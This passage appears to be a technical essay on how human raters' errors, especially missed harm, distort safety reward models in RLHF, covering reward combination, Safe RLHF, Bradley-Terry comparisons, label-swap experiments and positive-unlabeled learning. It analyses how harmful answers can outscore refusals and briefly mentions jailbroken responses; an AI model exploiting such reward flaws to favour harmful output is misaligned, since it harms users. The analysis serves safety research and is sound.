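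Once the reward includes helpfulness, a harmful response can get the highest reward even though the safety score ranks it last. Suppose the developer adds the log-odds of passing to a helpfulness score, which is 0.5 for a polite refusal and 5.0 for a harmful but thorough answer. With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the refusal gets 0.5 + 3.9 = 4.4 and the harmful answer gets 5.0 − 0.4 = 4.6. The harmful answer gets the higher reward whenever its lead in helpfulness exceeds 4.3 points, the gap between the two safety scores. With perfect ratings that gap would have no upper limit, so a confident enough prediction of harm could outweigh any lead in helpfulness.

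Equal errors would be worse here, because the refusal would get 1.8 and the harmful answer 3.7. If the developer added the probability of passing instead of its log-odds, the two raters would be equally bad, because harm could then lower the reward by at most J, or 0.58, with either rater.

The result differs when the developer multiplies the scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation is supposed to get a safety score of 0, which makes the reward 0 however helpful the response is. A refusal can still earn a fair reward if it is well explained and offers alternatives.

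Now suppose that the safety score were a probability of passing, learned from fallible raters. (OpenAI's score also reflects how severe a violation is, so this is a simplification.) A clearly harmful response would get a safety score equal to the miss rate, not 0. Let the refusal have a helpfulness of 0.3 and the harmful answer 0.9:

- with m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, the refusal gets 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.29 and the harmful answer gets 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36;
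- with both rates at 0.21, the refusal gets 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.24 and the harmful answer gets 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.19.

Although J is the same for both raters, the harmful answer gets the higher score only with the rater whose errors are mostly misses. A product depends on the ratio between the safety scores, and a high miss rate shrinks that ratio most. Developers who multiply scores therefore have particular reason to worry about misses.

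Another option is to keep the two scores separate. In DeepSeek-R1, each general prompt belonged to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset, and only the matching reward model scored the responses, so helpfulness could not offset harm in a response to a safety prompt. But the safety reward presumably does not discourage needless refusals on those prompts.

### When errors depend on the content

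Everything so far assumes that raters miss all kinds of harm equally often. An error is content-dependent if its probability also varies with other features of the response, such as how subtle the harm is or how alarming the wording. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate then become functions m(x) and f(x). Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula:

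P(flagged | x) = f(x) + [1 − m(x) − f(x)] p(x)

A single line no longer connects harm to flags. A response can have a higher flag probability because it is more likely to be harmful, or because raters tend to flag that kind of response.

Suppose raters flag subtle harm 20% of the time and alarming but benign text 25% of the time. A reward model that learns these probabilities perfectly gives the subtle harm a reward of 1.4 and the benign text 1.1, so the harmful response ranks higher. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off low enough to catch the subtle harm also catches the benign text. Giving safety more weight in the total reward increases the harmful response's lead. Collecting more ratings with the same error rates doesn't correct the order either, because it only makes the estimates of these probabilities more precise.

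The average error rates give no sign of the problem. The batch of 1,000 responses could be made up like this:

| Kind of response | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm | 35 | 27 | 77% |
| Subtle harm | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Alarming but benign | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Other benign | 910 | 9 | 1% |

Raters still flag 30 of the 50 harmful responses and 19 of the 950 benign ones, so m remains 0.40, f 0.02 and J 0.58. Raters catch most of the obvious cases, which make up 70% of the harmful responses, and this keeps the average miss rate down. The reward model would also get an excellent score on a general test of ranking. If we pair every harmful response with every benign one, the model ranks the harmful one lower in 98.7% of the pairs. The errors are all in the 600 pairs that match a subtly harmful response with a benign one that sounds alarming.

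Those pairs can come up in training far more often than 1.3% of the time, because training compares responses to the same prompt. A question about poisons could easily produce both a frank, accurate safety warning and a calm answer with a dangerous mistake. The reward model could be wrong almost every time on such prompts.

Some content-dependent errors preserve the ranking. Menon and colleagues prove that this happens if errors depend only on how likely the response is to be harmful, they are most common where that probability is near one half, and the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate does not increase as harm becomes more likely. They consider this a reasonable model of human raters, who make more mistakes on harder cases.

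That seems right for borderline cases, such as a joke that may or may not be demeaning, but raters can also find clear-cut cases hard. An expert would have no doubt that a tenfold overdose is harmful, so a model that recognised the overdose would put p(x) near 1, where the theorem requires errors to be rare. A hurried rater without medical training may still miss the overdose. The ranking is therefore more at risk where raters lack time or knowledge than where the guidelines are vague.

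Real datasets contain errors of the kinds in the example. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched several safety datasets for wrong labels. In BeaverTails, they found a reply labelled "unsafe" that only told a user that hacking Amazon to get free books is not legally possible. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), BeaverTails counts a response as safe if it neutralises the risk in the user's request, so the word "hack" seems to have triggered a false alarm. In a related dataset, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found a list of insults for French people labelled "safe". These examples don't show how often such errors occur, and the 20% and 25% above are invented.

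### Where the errors enter Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that learned directly from harm labels on single responses. The system is now mainly of historical interest because it trained Alpaca-7B, which is far weaker than current models, but the paper explains the method in enough detail to trace the effect of rating errors.

Crowdworkers labelled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From the helpfulness comparisons, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R. From the harmlessness data, they trained a separate "cost model" C, for which a higher score means more harm. The part of its loss that uses the single labels is

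−log σ(s · C)

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 if the crowdworker labelled the response harmful and −1 otherwise. On its own, this term is smallest when C equals the log-odds of a flag, which is the reward in the earlier table with its sign reversed.

The rest of the loss comes from the comparisons and depends only on differences between costs, so only the single labels determine which responses have a cost of zero. Dai and colleagues treat zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. If crowdworkers err mostly by missing harm, that boundary is in the wrong place. With m = 0.40 and f = 0.02, and ignoring the comparisons, a response has a negative cost if it is less than 83% likely to be harmful.

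The policy's training then depends on this boundary. Ideally, Dai and colleagues would maximise R while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because that is hard to enforce, they require only that the average cost plus an adjustable margin d be at or below zero. In this example, clearly harmful responses cost 0.4 and clearly benign ones cost −3.9, so each benign response can offset more than nine harmful ones. With d set to zero, a policy could meet the requirement with up to 91% of its responses harmful. If both error rates were 0.21, that limit would be 50%.

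These are limits on what the rule allows, not predictions of what a policy would do. A developer can also tighten the rule by raising d, but the right value depends on the rater's error rates. To allow no more than 5% harmful responses, d would have to be about 3.7 with the first rater and 1.2 with the second.

Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the helpfulness reward, with seven multiples between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low multiples improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and moderate multiples still did worse than the constraint. When they used the log-odds from an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harm fell much less than it did with the combined cost model.

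Later methods have mostly changed the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Either could make it harder for benign responses to offset harmful ones. But a guarantee about a learned cost applies to harm only if the zero point is correct.

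The labels in Safe RLHF may not have had this problem. Zhu and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers missed 10.7% of the harmful responses in the dataset and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the benign ones. With those rates, the 50% cut-off would correspond to a 49% probability of harm, very close to the intended 50%. For BeaverTails, the estimates were 11.1% and 15.4%, so the false-alarm rate was again slightly higher than the miss rate. Harm is common in both datasets, so this fits the earlier finding that misses dominate mainly when harm is rare.

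These estimates are rough, however. Zhu and colleagues had no gold labels, so they based the estimates on how often similar responses received the same label. They assumed that a response and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, and that the error rates are constant. When annotators checked 1,000 of the method's proposed corrections to a different dataset of online comments, they agreed with only 415. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used another automatic tool on a version of the Safe RLHF data and found only 1.44% of the samples suspect.

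The method can also fail to detect misses that depend on a response's content. If raters flag a cluster of similar, subtly harmful responses only 20% of the time, most neighbours are labelled "safe". The cluster then looks like a benign one with a 20% false-alarm rate, so the method would treat the misses as correct labels and the correct flags as errors.

Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the error rates were not constant. Crowdworkers labelled 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of test prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. If they had flagged 12.5% of all benign responses, as the estimate for the training data implies, they could hardly have flagged less than 12.5% of the final model's responses. The crowdworkers may have labelled the test responses more carefully, or the estimate may be too high. But the final model's benign responses may also have been easier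 to recognise as benign, in which case the false-alarm rate depended on the content.

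## Comparisons of two responses: which asymmetry cancels and which remains

When raters compare two responses, randomising the order cancels out a bias toward whichever response comes first. It doesn't cancel out a tendency to miss harm, because a rater who overlooks the harm in a response may favour it in either position. If this happens often enough, the reward model will rank a harmful response above a benign one, even if raters never flag a benign response as harmful. If raters instead scored each response separately, the same miss rate would leave the ranking intact, as long as they missed every kind of harm equally often.

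### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models that learn from comparisons rely on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, so A's lead, r_A − r_B, is the log-odds that A wins. A wins 50% of the time with a lead of 0, 73% with a lead of 1, and 88% with a lead of 2. The comparison loss described earlier, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), is lowest for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

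In this model, score differences add up. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C. When the differences implied by raters' choices don't add up this way, no set of scores can match those choices exactly, so training produces scores that fit them only approximately.

### Why errors of position can cancel

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, state in one sentence that symmetric and asymmetric errors are equivalent in comparison data, because swapping the two responses changes the correct label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a version of this claim and use it to justify their training method, SymPO. The proof has three premises:

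- Each record contains two responses in order and a label, which is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second won.
- The chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. It is ε₊ when the first response is really better and ε₋ when the second is.
- The reward model's prediction is a difference of scores, r₁ − r₂.

The argument then takes five steps.

1. The loss on a record depends only on the label multiplied by r₁ − r₂.
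2. If we swap the two responses and change the sign of the label, both factors change sign. Their product stays the same, and so does the loss.
3. We can therefore swap any records we like without changing the total loss. Suppose we toss a coin for each record and swap the responses on heads.
4. The better response now comes first in half of the records. No correct label has become wrong, because the true label and the recorded label change sign together.
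5. Let q be the share of records in which the better response originally came first. Among the records where it comes first now, a share q kept their order and have the error rate ε₊. The rest are swapped records with the error rate ε₋. The same mixture makes up the records where the better response now comes second.

Both groups therefore have the same error rate:

ε = qε₊ + (1 − q)ε₋

In an example from Nishimori and colleagues, the first response is better in 80% of records. Raters never err on those, but they mislabel half of the others. In the loss, this very one-sided error is equivalent to a symmetric error rate of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or a 10% chance of error in either direction.

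Symmetric errors do limited damage to comparisons. Liang and colleagues show that if a share ε of the labels flips at random, the best-fitting probability that A beats B changes from P to P + (1 − 2P)ε. With ε at 0.1, a response that should win 90% of the time appears to win 82%. As with equal error rates on single ratings, the better response in each pair still appears better as long as ε is below one half, because no probability crosses 50%.

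The 10% rate in the equivalence is an average over the dataset, and the proof doesn't show that the rate is the same for each pair of responses. Suppose a developer always puts model X's response first and model Y's second, and that for some prompt, careful raters would prefer X's response 45% of the time. If the error rate is 0 when X's response should be preferred and 0.5 when Y's should be, X's response is recorded as preferred 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 72.5% of the time, so the reward model ranks it higher. Swapping the records afterwards can't help because, by step 2, swaps leave the loss unchanged.

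The developer has to randomise the order of the responses before the raters see them. Both kinds of error then affect each response equally often, at an average rate of 25%. X's recorded share becomes 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 47.5%, which is correctly below 50%.

Randomising the order of the two responses removes only errors that depend on position. Nishimori and colleagues give an example of asymmetric error in which an annotator always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. That annotator would choose GPT-4's response in either position, so randomising the order would not reduce the bias.

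### Missed harm follows the response

Missed harm behaves like the bias toward GPT-4. Consider a comparison between a harmful response and a benign one, with raters who never raise false alarms. A rater who notices the harm, which happens with probability 1 − m, picks the benign response. A rater who misses it chooses by helpfulness. If the harmful response leads by h log-odds units on helpfulness, then

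P(harmful response wins) = m × σ(h)

When the harmful response leads by 2, a rater who misses the harm picks it 88% of the time. The harmful response therefore wins 0.4 × 0.88 = 35% of all comparisons when the miss rate is 0.4, and 53% when the miss rate is 0.6. The table shows its share of wins for other values, which are also invented.

| Miss rate | No lead in helpfulness | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 |
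|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 35% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 53% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 70% | 79% |

The harmful response can't win more often than raters miss the harm, so it never wins a majority of these direct comparisons if they notice the harm at least half the time. With a lead of 2, it wins a majority once the miss rate passes 57%.

Missed harms distort the ranking less when raters judge each response separately than when they compare two. With a miss rate of 0.6 and no false alarms, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is still 0.4, so a reward model trained on flags ranks the two responses correctly. In a comparison, a rater who misses the harm still has to choose a response, and the harmful one may look better.

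The result therefore depends on the instructions raters receive. In Safe RLHF, raters compared responses for harmlessness separately from helpfulness. If raters who notice no harm choose at random, the "no lead" column applies, and the harmful response always loses the majority. But they may still favor the more fluent or confident answer, which would restore some of the lead.

Swapping the two responses changes none of these figures. With m at 0.4 and a lead of 2, raters choose the harmful response 35% of the time whether it comes first or second. The lemma's ε₊ and ε₋ are therefore already equal for these pairs, and a developer who compared error rates by position would find no asymmetry. The asymmetry that matters here is between harmful and benign responses, whereas the lemma equalises errors between first and second place.

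Missed harm violates the lemma's second premise, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the pair. In this model, that chance is 35% when one response is harmful and zero when raters compare two benign responses by helpfulness. If 5% of pairs contain one harmful response, only about 1.8% of all labels are wrong, but every one of those errors favours the harmful response.

Nishimori and colleagues assume that errors are unrelated to content, but acknowledge that real preference data often violate this assumption. For example, they write that annotators more often mislabel pairs of similar responses. Pan and colleagues, in their work on optimal transport, likewise write that most methods for handling noisy preferences assume uniform error rates within each class, although annotators typically disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Missed harm is a further problem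 because its errors also consistently go in one direction.

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) separates comparisons that are "hard because close", where the two responses are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference is large but takes effort to see. At a miss rate of 57%, the harmful and the benign response in the example each win about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that comparison therefore gives them equal scores, as it would for two equally good benign responses. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the difference.

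The same mechanism favours subtle harm over obvious harm. Suppose two responses are harmful and equally helpful, and a rater notices the harm in one 90% of the time and in the other 30% of the time, independently. A rater who notices harm in only one response picks the other, and otherwise chooses at random. The rater notices only the obvious harm 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7) and notices both harms or neither 34% of the time. The response with the subtler harm therefore wins 80% of the time (63% plus half of 34%), even if its harm is the more serious of the two.

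### Why one score per response cannot fit the mixture

The recorded choices mix two standards, because some raters compare the responses by harm and others by helpfulness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Whether the rater noticed the harm is hidden context in this sense.

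Three responses to one prompt are enough to show the difficulty. Let R be a refusal, S a safe and helpful answer, and H a harmful answer that looks exactly as helpful as S. Both answers lead the refusal by 2 log-odds units on helpfulness, and the miss rate is 0.4. Raters would then choose as follows:

| Comparison | Winner | Share of wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and R | S | 88% | 2.00 |
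| R and H | R | 65% | 0.61 |
| S and H | S | 80% | 1.39 |

If leads added up, S would lead H by 2.00 + 0.61 = 2.61. The actual lead is 1.39, so no three scores can match all three comparisons. Xing proves that, in general, one score per response fits the choices exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

The scores that training produces then depend on which pairs the developer collected. Setting the refusal's score to zero gives:

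| Pairs collected | Score of S | Score of R | Score of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–R and R–H | 2.00 | 0 | −0.61 |
| S–R and S–H | 2.00 | 0 | +0.61 |
| R–H and S–H | 0.78 | 0 | −0.61 |

In the middle row, the developer never had raters compare the harmful answer with the refusal. The harmful answer's score comes only from its comparison with S, where it did fairly well for a harmful response because many raters saw no difference. The reward model therefore ranks the harmful answer above the refusal, although 65% of raters would have chosen the refusal if shown both.

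Collecting all the pairs equally often helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the pairs are a uniform random sample, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. With a miss rate of 0.4, these averages are 84% for S, 38% for R and 28% for H, which is the right order. With a miss rate of 0.55, they are 80% for S, 38% for H and 32% for R. The harmful answer now ranks above the refusal, even though the refusal would win 52% of direct comparisons.

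Symmetric random errors do not cause this reversal. They pull every response's average toward 50% by the same proportion, so the order under uniform sampling stays the same.

Even if no one misses harm completely, a ranking can also go wrong when raters see some differences more clearly than others. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The majority is right in every pair, but raters see the difference between the lower two much more clearly than the other differences. The middle response wins so heavily against the worst one that the fit ranks it above the best. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a related counterexample with two groups of responses. The log-odds of the comparisons between the groups favour one group overall, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward.

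How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Xing looked for it in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two chatbots. After removing ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging quality may take more attention.

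That is evidence against a single score, but the average misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison before allowing for chance. Xing also notes that pooling votes across people and prompts can produce the same pattern, so limited attention may not be the cause. The votes compare whole models on general quality, and a small average misfit is little evidence of how well a single score fits the rare pairs in which one response is harmful.

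Anthropic's preference dataset contains a more obvious mixture, because raters compared some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on both parts to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. The range showed where the two goals conflicted. Scoring responses cautiously within that range made the model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" responses, which a chatbot gives when a user has tricked it into ignoring its safety training. Cautious scoring could also help with harm that some raters miss, if a fair number of others notice it. If nearly all raters miss the harm, their choices will agree and the range will give little warning.

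### What label-swap experiments show

Researchers usually test how well reward models tolerate bad comparisons by swapping the winner and loser in some of the training pairs. Shen, Sharma and Qin did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), using four public datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy. The more labels were swapped, the closer the models' predicted probabilities moved to 50%, as the formula from Liang and colleagues implies.

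A model that keeps 90% of its original accuracy loses more than 10% of its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 63% loses about a third of that advantage.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the test on the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset, using two small models, DeBERTa and Gemma-2-2B. The study is mainly about "choice blindness", in which people don't notice that someone has replaced their choice. Fifty online participants compared AI responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't object in 91% of these trials. This suggests that many of the preferences were weakly held, though the experiment didn't measure how often people overlook harm.

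To see what unreliable labels do to a reward model, Wu swapped between 10% and 50% of them at random. Accuracy hardly moved at first:

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, fell much faster. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay high while the gap shrinks. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length, apparently because the model relied on this surface feature instead.

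Wu also tried targeted swaps of 30% of the labels. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins preserved most of the signal, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins removed nearly all of it. With DeBERTa, the small-margin swaps changed the preferred response in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin swaps and about 20% for random swaps at the same rate. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on which pairs are mislabeled.

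These targeted swaps still don't test the effect of missed harm. Wu chose the pairs by margin and swapped them regardless of which response was harmful, so the errors didn't consistently favor harmful or harmless responses. Selecting pairs with small margins can also leave out hidden harm, because a reward model that has learned to prefer a fluent, harmful answer can favor it by a large margin.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons in which raters also say how much better one response is, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They corrupted the labels in two ways before training a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Random noise replaced a label with any level on the scale. "Systematic shift" noise moved a label one level up or down with equal chance. The table gives the resulting scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

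| Labels corrupted | Average, random noise | Average, shift noise | Safety, random noise | Safety, shift noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 | 0.878 | 0.895 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.850 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 | 0.480 | 0.853 |

On average, the model did as well when every label was shifted by one level as when none were. This is not very surprising, because a one-level shift can never reverse a preference. A label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, so at worst a slight preference becomes a tie. The shifts are also equally likely to go up or down, so they don't consistently favour one response. By contrast, a rater who misses harm can turn a −3 into a +2, and this error favours the harmful response every time.

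Afsharrad and colleagues also found that their method usually worked better when it treated the two ends of the scale as mirror images, and they took this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But this symmetry is again between positions. Preferring the first response by two levels should indicate the same strength of preference as preferring the second by two levels, and this would hold even for raters who miss most harm.

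A developer therefore learns little about missed harm from a random-swap test, even when the total number of wrong labels is the same. If 500 of 10,000 pairs contain one harmful and one benign response, then with a miss rate of 0.6 and a helpfulness lead of 2, raters prefer the harmful response in about 264 of the 500. These wrong labels are only 2.6% of the total, far below the rates at which accuracy fell noticeably in these experiments. If the developer instead swapped 2.6% of correct labels at random, only about 13 of the 500 pairs would favour the harmful response, and the reward model would easily learn to rank the benign response higher.

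Accuracy would barely show the difference. Even if the reward model ranked the harmful response higher in all 500 pairs, its accuracy against gold labels would fall by at most 5 percentage points. Against labels from the same raters, it would score slightly higher than a model that ranked every pair correctly, because the raters chose the harmful response in 53% of these pairs. Wu's test set has this weakness because its "clean" labels come from the dataset's original raters and contain any errors they made by missing harm.

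A better test would start with pairs that have gold labels for harm. To make the errors depend on harm, the experimenter would label the more helpful response as the winner in a chosen share of the pairs where that response is harmful. The main measure would be the reward model's accuracy on other gold-labelled pairs of this kind, reported separately from its accuracy on the rest.

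## When flags can be trusted but passes cannot: positive-unlabeled learning

If raters never flag benign responses, a developer can correct a reward model for missed harm. But the developer needs outside knowledge of how common harm is, because the same flags could come from rare harm that raters usually catch or from more common harm that they often miss. The correction also assumes that raters catch every kind of harm equally often. When harm is rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can make the correction unreliable.

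If raters had raised none of the 19 false alarms in the earlier batch of 1,000 single ratings, they would have flagged 30 of the 50 harmful responses and passed the other 20 along with all 950 benign ones. Every flagged response would then be harmful, but so would 20 of the 970 passed responses, so the developer could treat the passed responses as unlabeled.

Researchers call this problem positive-unlabeled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records. These list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have, so someone with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

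The "positive" class here is the harmful one. Researchers who study rewards often use the same mathematics but call a success or a satisfied user the positive example.

### From flags to probabilities of harm

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the labelled examples are "selected completely at random" from the positive class. For harm ratings, this means that raters flag every harmful response with the same probability, 1 − m, whatever else it contains. A response gets a flag only if it is harmful and the rater notices, so

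P(flagged | x) = (1 − m) p(x)

This is the earlier formula f + J p(x) with f set to zero. If m is 0.40, raters flag a response that is certain to be harmful 60% of the time and a response with a 50% chance of being harmful 30% of the time. A developer who knows m can divide the reward model's flag probabilities by 0.6 to get probabilities of harm, which doesn't change the order of the responses.

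The relation also shows how much suspicion remains after a pass:

P(harmful | passed, x) = m p(x) / [1 − (1 − m) p(x)]

For a response with a 50% chance of harm, this is 0.20/0.70, or 29%. Elkan and Noto use this number as a training weight. They put two copies of each unlabeled example in the training data, one marked positive and one marked negative. Here the copy marked harmful would have a weight of 0.29 and the copy marked benign 0.71.

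To estimate 1 − m, Elkan and Noto average the model's flag probability over labelled examples that it did not train on. In an artificial dataset where they had labelled 20% of the positive examples, this gave 19.3%. But the method works only if the features of each labelled example leave no doubt that it is positive. Suppose raters miss 40% of harmful responses, so 1 − m is 0.6, and the flagged responses look, on average, only 80% likely to be harmful. The average flag probability is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the developer would wrongly conclude that raters miss 52% of harmful responses.

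### Rare harm or missed harm

The expected share of flagged responses is π(1 − m), where π is the prevalence. Many combinations of the two give the same 30 flags in 1,000 responses:

| Prevalence | Harmful responses | Miss rate | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 6% | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 30% | 300 | 0.9 | 30 |

Rating a million more responses would make the estimate of the 3% flag rate more precise but would not show which row is true. In Bekker and Davis's terms, the prevalence is not identifiable without further assumptions.

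Looking at the content of the responses narrows the possible values of m but doesn't determine m exactly. If every p(x) were twice as high and 1 − m half as high, raters would flag each kind of response exactly as often as before. The only limit is that no probability of harm can exceed 100%, so if raters flag some kind of response 60% of the time, m can't be higher than 0.4. To conclude that m is exactly 0.4, the developer must also know that this kind of response is always harmful, which the developer can't learn from the flags.

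The ambiguity affects testing as well as training. Bekker and Davis point out that a developer can estimate what share of positive examples a model catches, but not what share of its detections are correct. Suppose a reward model catches 90% of the flagged responses in a test set. If raters flag harm completely at random, it should also catch 90% of the harmful responses they missed. Suppose it also marks 60 of 1,000 responses as harmful. If 3% of the 1,000 are harmful, 27 of those 60 detections would be correct, but if 6% are harmful, 54 would be. The same model could be wrong about more than half of the responses it marks or only a tenth of them.

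Comparing a condition's prevalence between two groups can be easier than estimating it in either one. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) shows how to estimate the ratio of the two prevalences when neither is known. The method allows the miss rate to differ between groups, but it assumes that cases with the same features are equally likely to be positive in both. The model can then learn p(x) up to an unknown constant factor, which cancels when the developer divides one group's average by the other's.

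To test the method outside medicine, Shanmugam and Pierson applied it to 400,000 comments on news sites. They estimated that toxicity was most common in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people.

An AI developer could use the method to compare harm in two products. But the same answer about drug doses might be acceptable in a tool for doctors and harmful in an app for teenagers, which would violate the assumption. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether a less restricted model predicts the labels better. If it does, at least one assumption is wrong, but a good fit doesn't prove they all hold.

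### Training without benign labels

A developer who knows the prevalence can train a model without any confirmed benign responses. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, set out the method. Let H be the loss a model incurs on a response if that response is harmful, and B the loss if it is benign. With binary cross-entropy and a predicted probability of harm q, H = −ln q and B = −ln(1 − q). The aim is to minimise the average loss over all responses, called the risk:

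risk = π × (average H over harmful responses) + (1 − π) × (average B over benign responses)

The developer has no benign sample with which to calculate the last term. But all responses together are a mixture of harmful and benign ones, so

average B over all responses = π × (average B over harmful) + (1 − π) × (average B over benign)

Rearranging gives the missing term as a difference:

(1 − π) × (average B over benign) = (average B over all) − π × (average B over harmful)

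If raters flag harm completely at random, the flagged responses are a fair sample of the harmful ones and can stand in for them:

risk = π × (average H over flagged) + [(average B over all) − π × (average B over flagged)]

In the batch of 1,000, with a prevalence of 5%, the 30 flagged responses have to represent 50 harmful ones. Each flagged response therefore counts as 5/3 of a harmful response and as 1 − 5/3 = −2/3 of a benign one. Each of the 970 passed responses counts as one benign response, and the 30 flagged ones subtract 20 from that total, leaving 950, the true number of benign responses. The formula removes the expected contribution of the 20 misses to the loss without identifying them.

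The weights depend heavily on the prevalence the developer enters. At 3%, each flagged response counts as one harmful response and no benign ones, which is ordinary training that treats every pass as correct. At 6%, each flagged response has a weight of 2 as harmful and −1 as benign. The ratings fit both prevalences equally well.

Unlabeled data can be surprisingly useful when there is a reliable figure for the prevalence. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that compares upper bounds on the error of models trained with and without confirmed negative examples. If the prevalence is 5%, 30 flagged responses and a separate sample of 1,000 unlabeled ones give a tighter bound than the same 30 flagged responses and 500 confirmed benign ones. The result applies only to models that are not too flexible, which rules out most modern neural networks. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) nevertheless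 uses the same risk formula to adapt language models to individual users.

### Why the estimated loss can fall below zero

The bracketed part of the risk estimates a loss on benign responses, so its true value can't be negative, but the estimate can be because it subtracts the flagged responses' B. A flexible model can memorise the 30 flagged responses and predict a 99.9% probability of harm for each, which gives each a B of 6.9. If the model also predicts 1% for every passed response, the bracket comes to about −0.13 per response. Raising the 99.9% to 99.9999% doubles the amount subtracted. Training can therefore keep reducing the estimated loss without the model learning to recognise any harm that raters missed.

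Kiryo and colleagues replace the bracket with zero whenever it is negative:

risk = π × (average H over flagged) + max{0, (average B over all) − π × (average B over flagged)}

In practice, the algorithm trains on small batches of data. When the bracket for a batch falls too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

They demonstrated the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the original formula, the loss on the training data went negative while the loss on new digits rose. With the non-negative version, the network finished with the lowest loss on new digits, lower even than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits.

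The non-negative estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, as long as the model's true loss on negative examples is above zero. It prevents one kind of overfitting, but doesn't correct for a wrong prevalence or for raters who catch some kinds of harm more often than others.

### One rated sample or two separate ones

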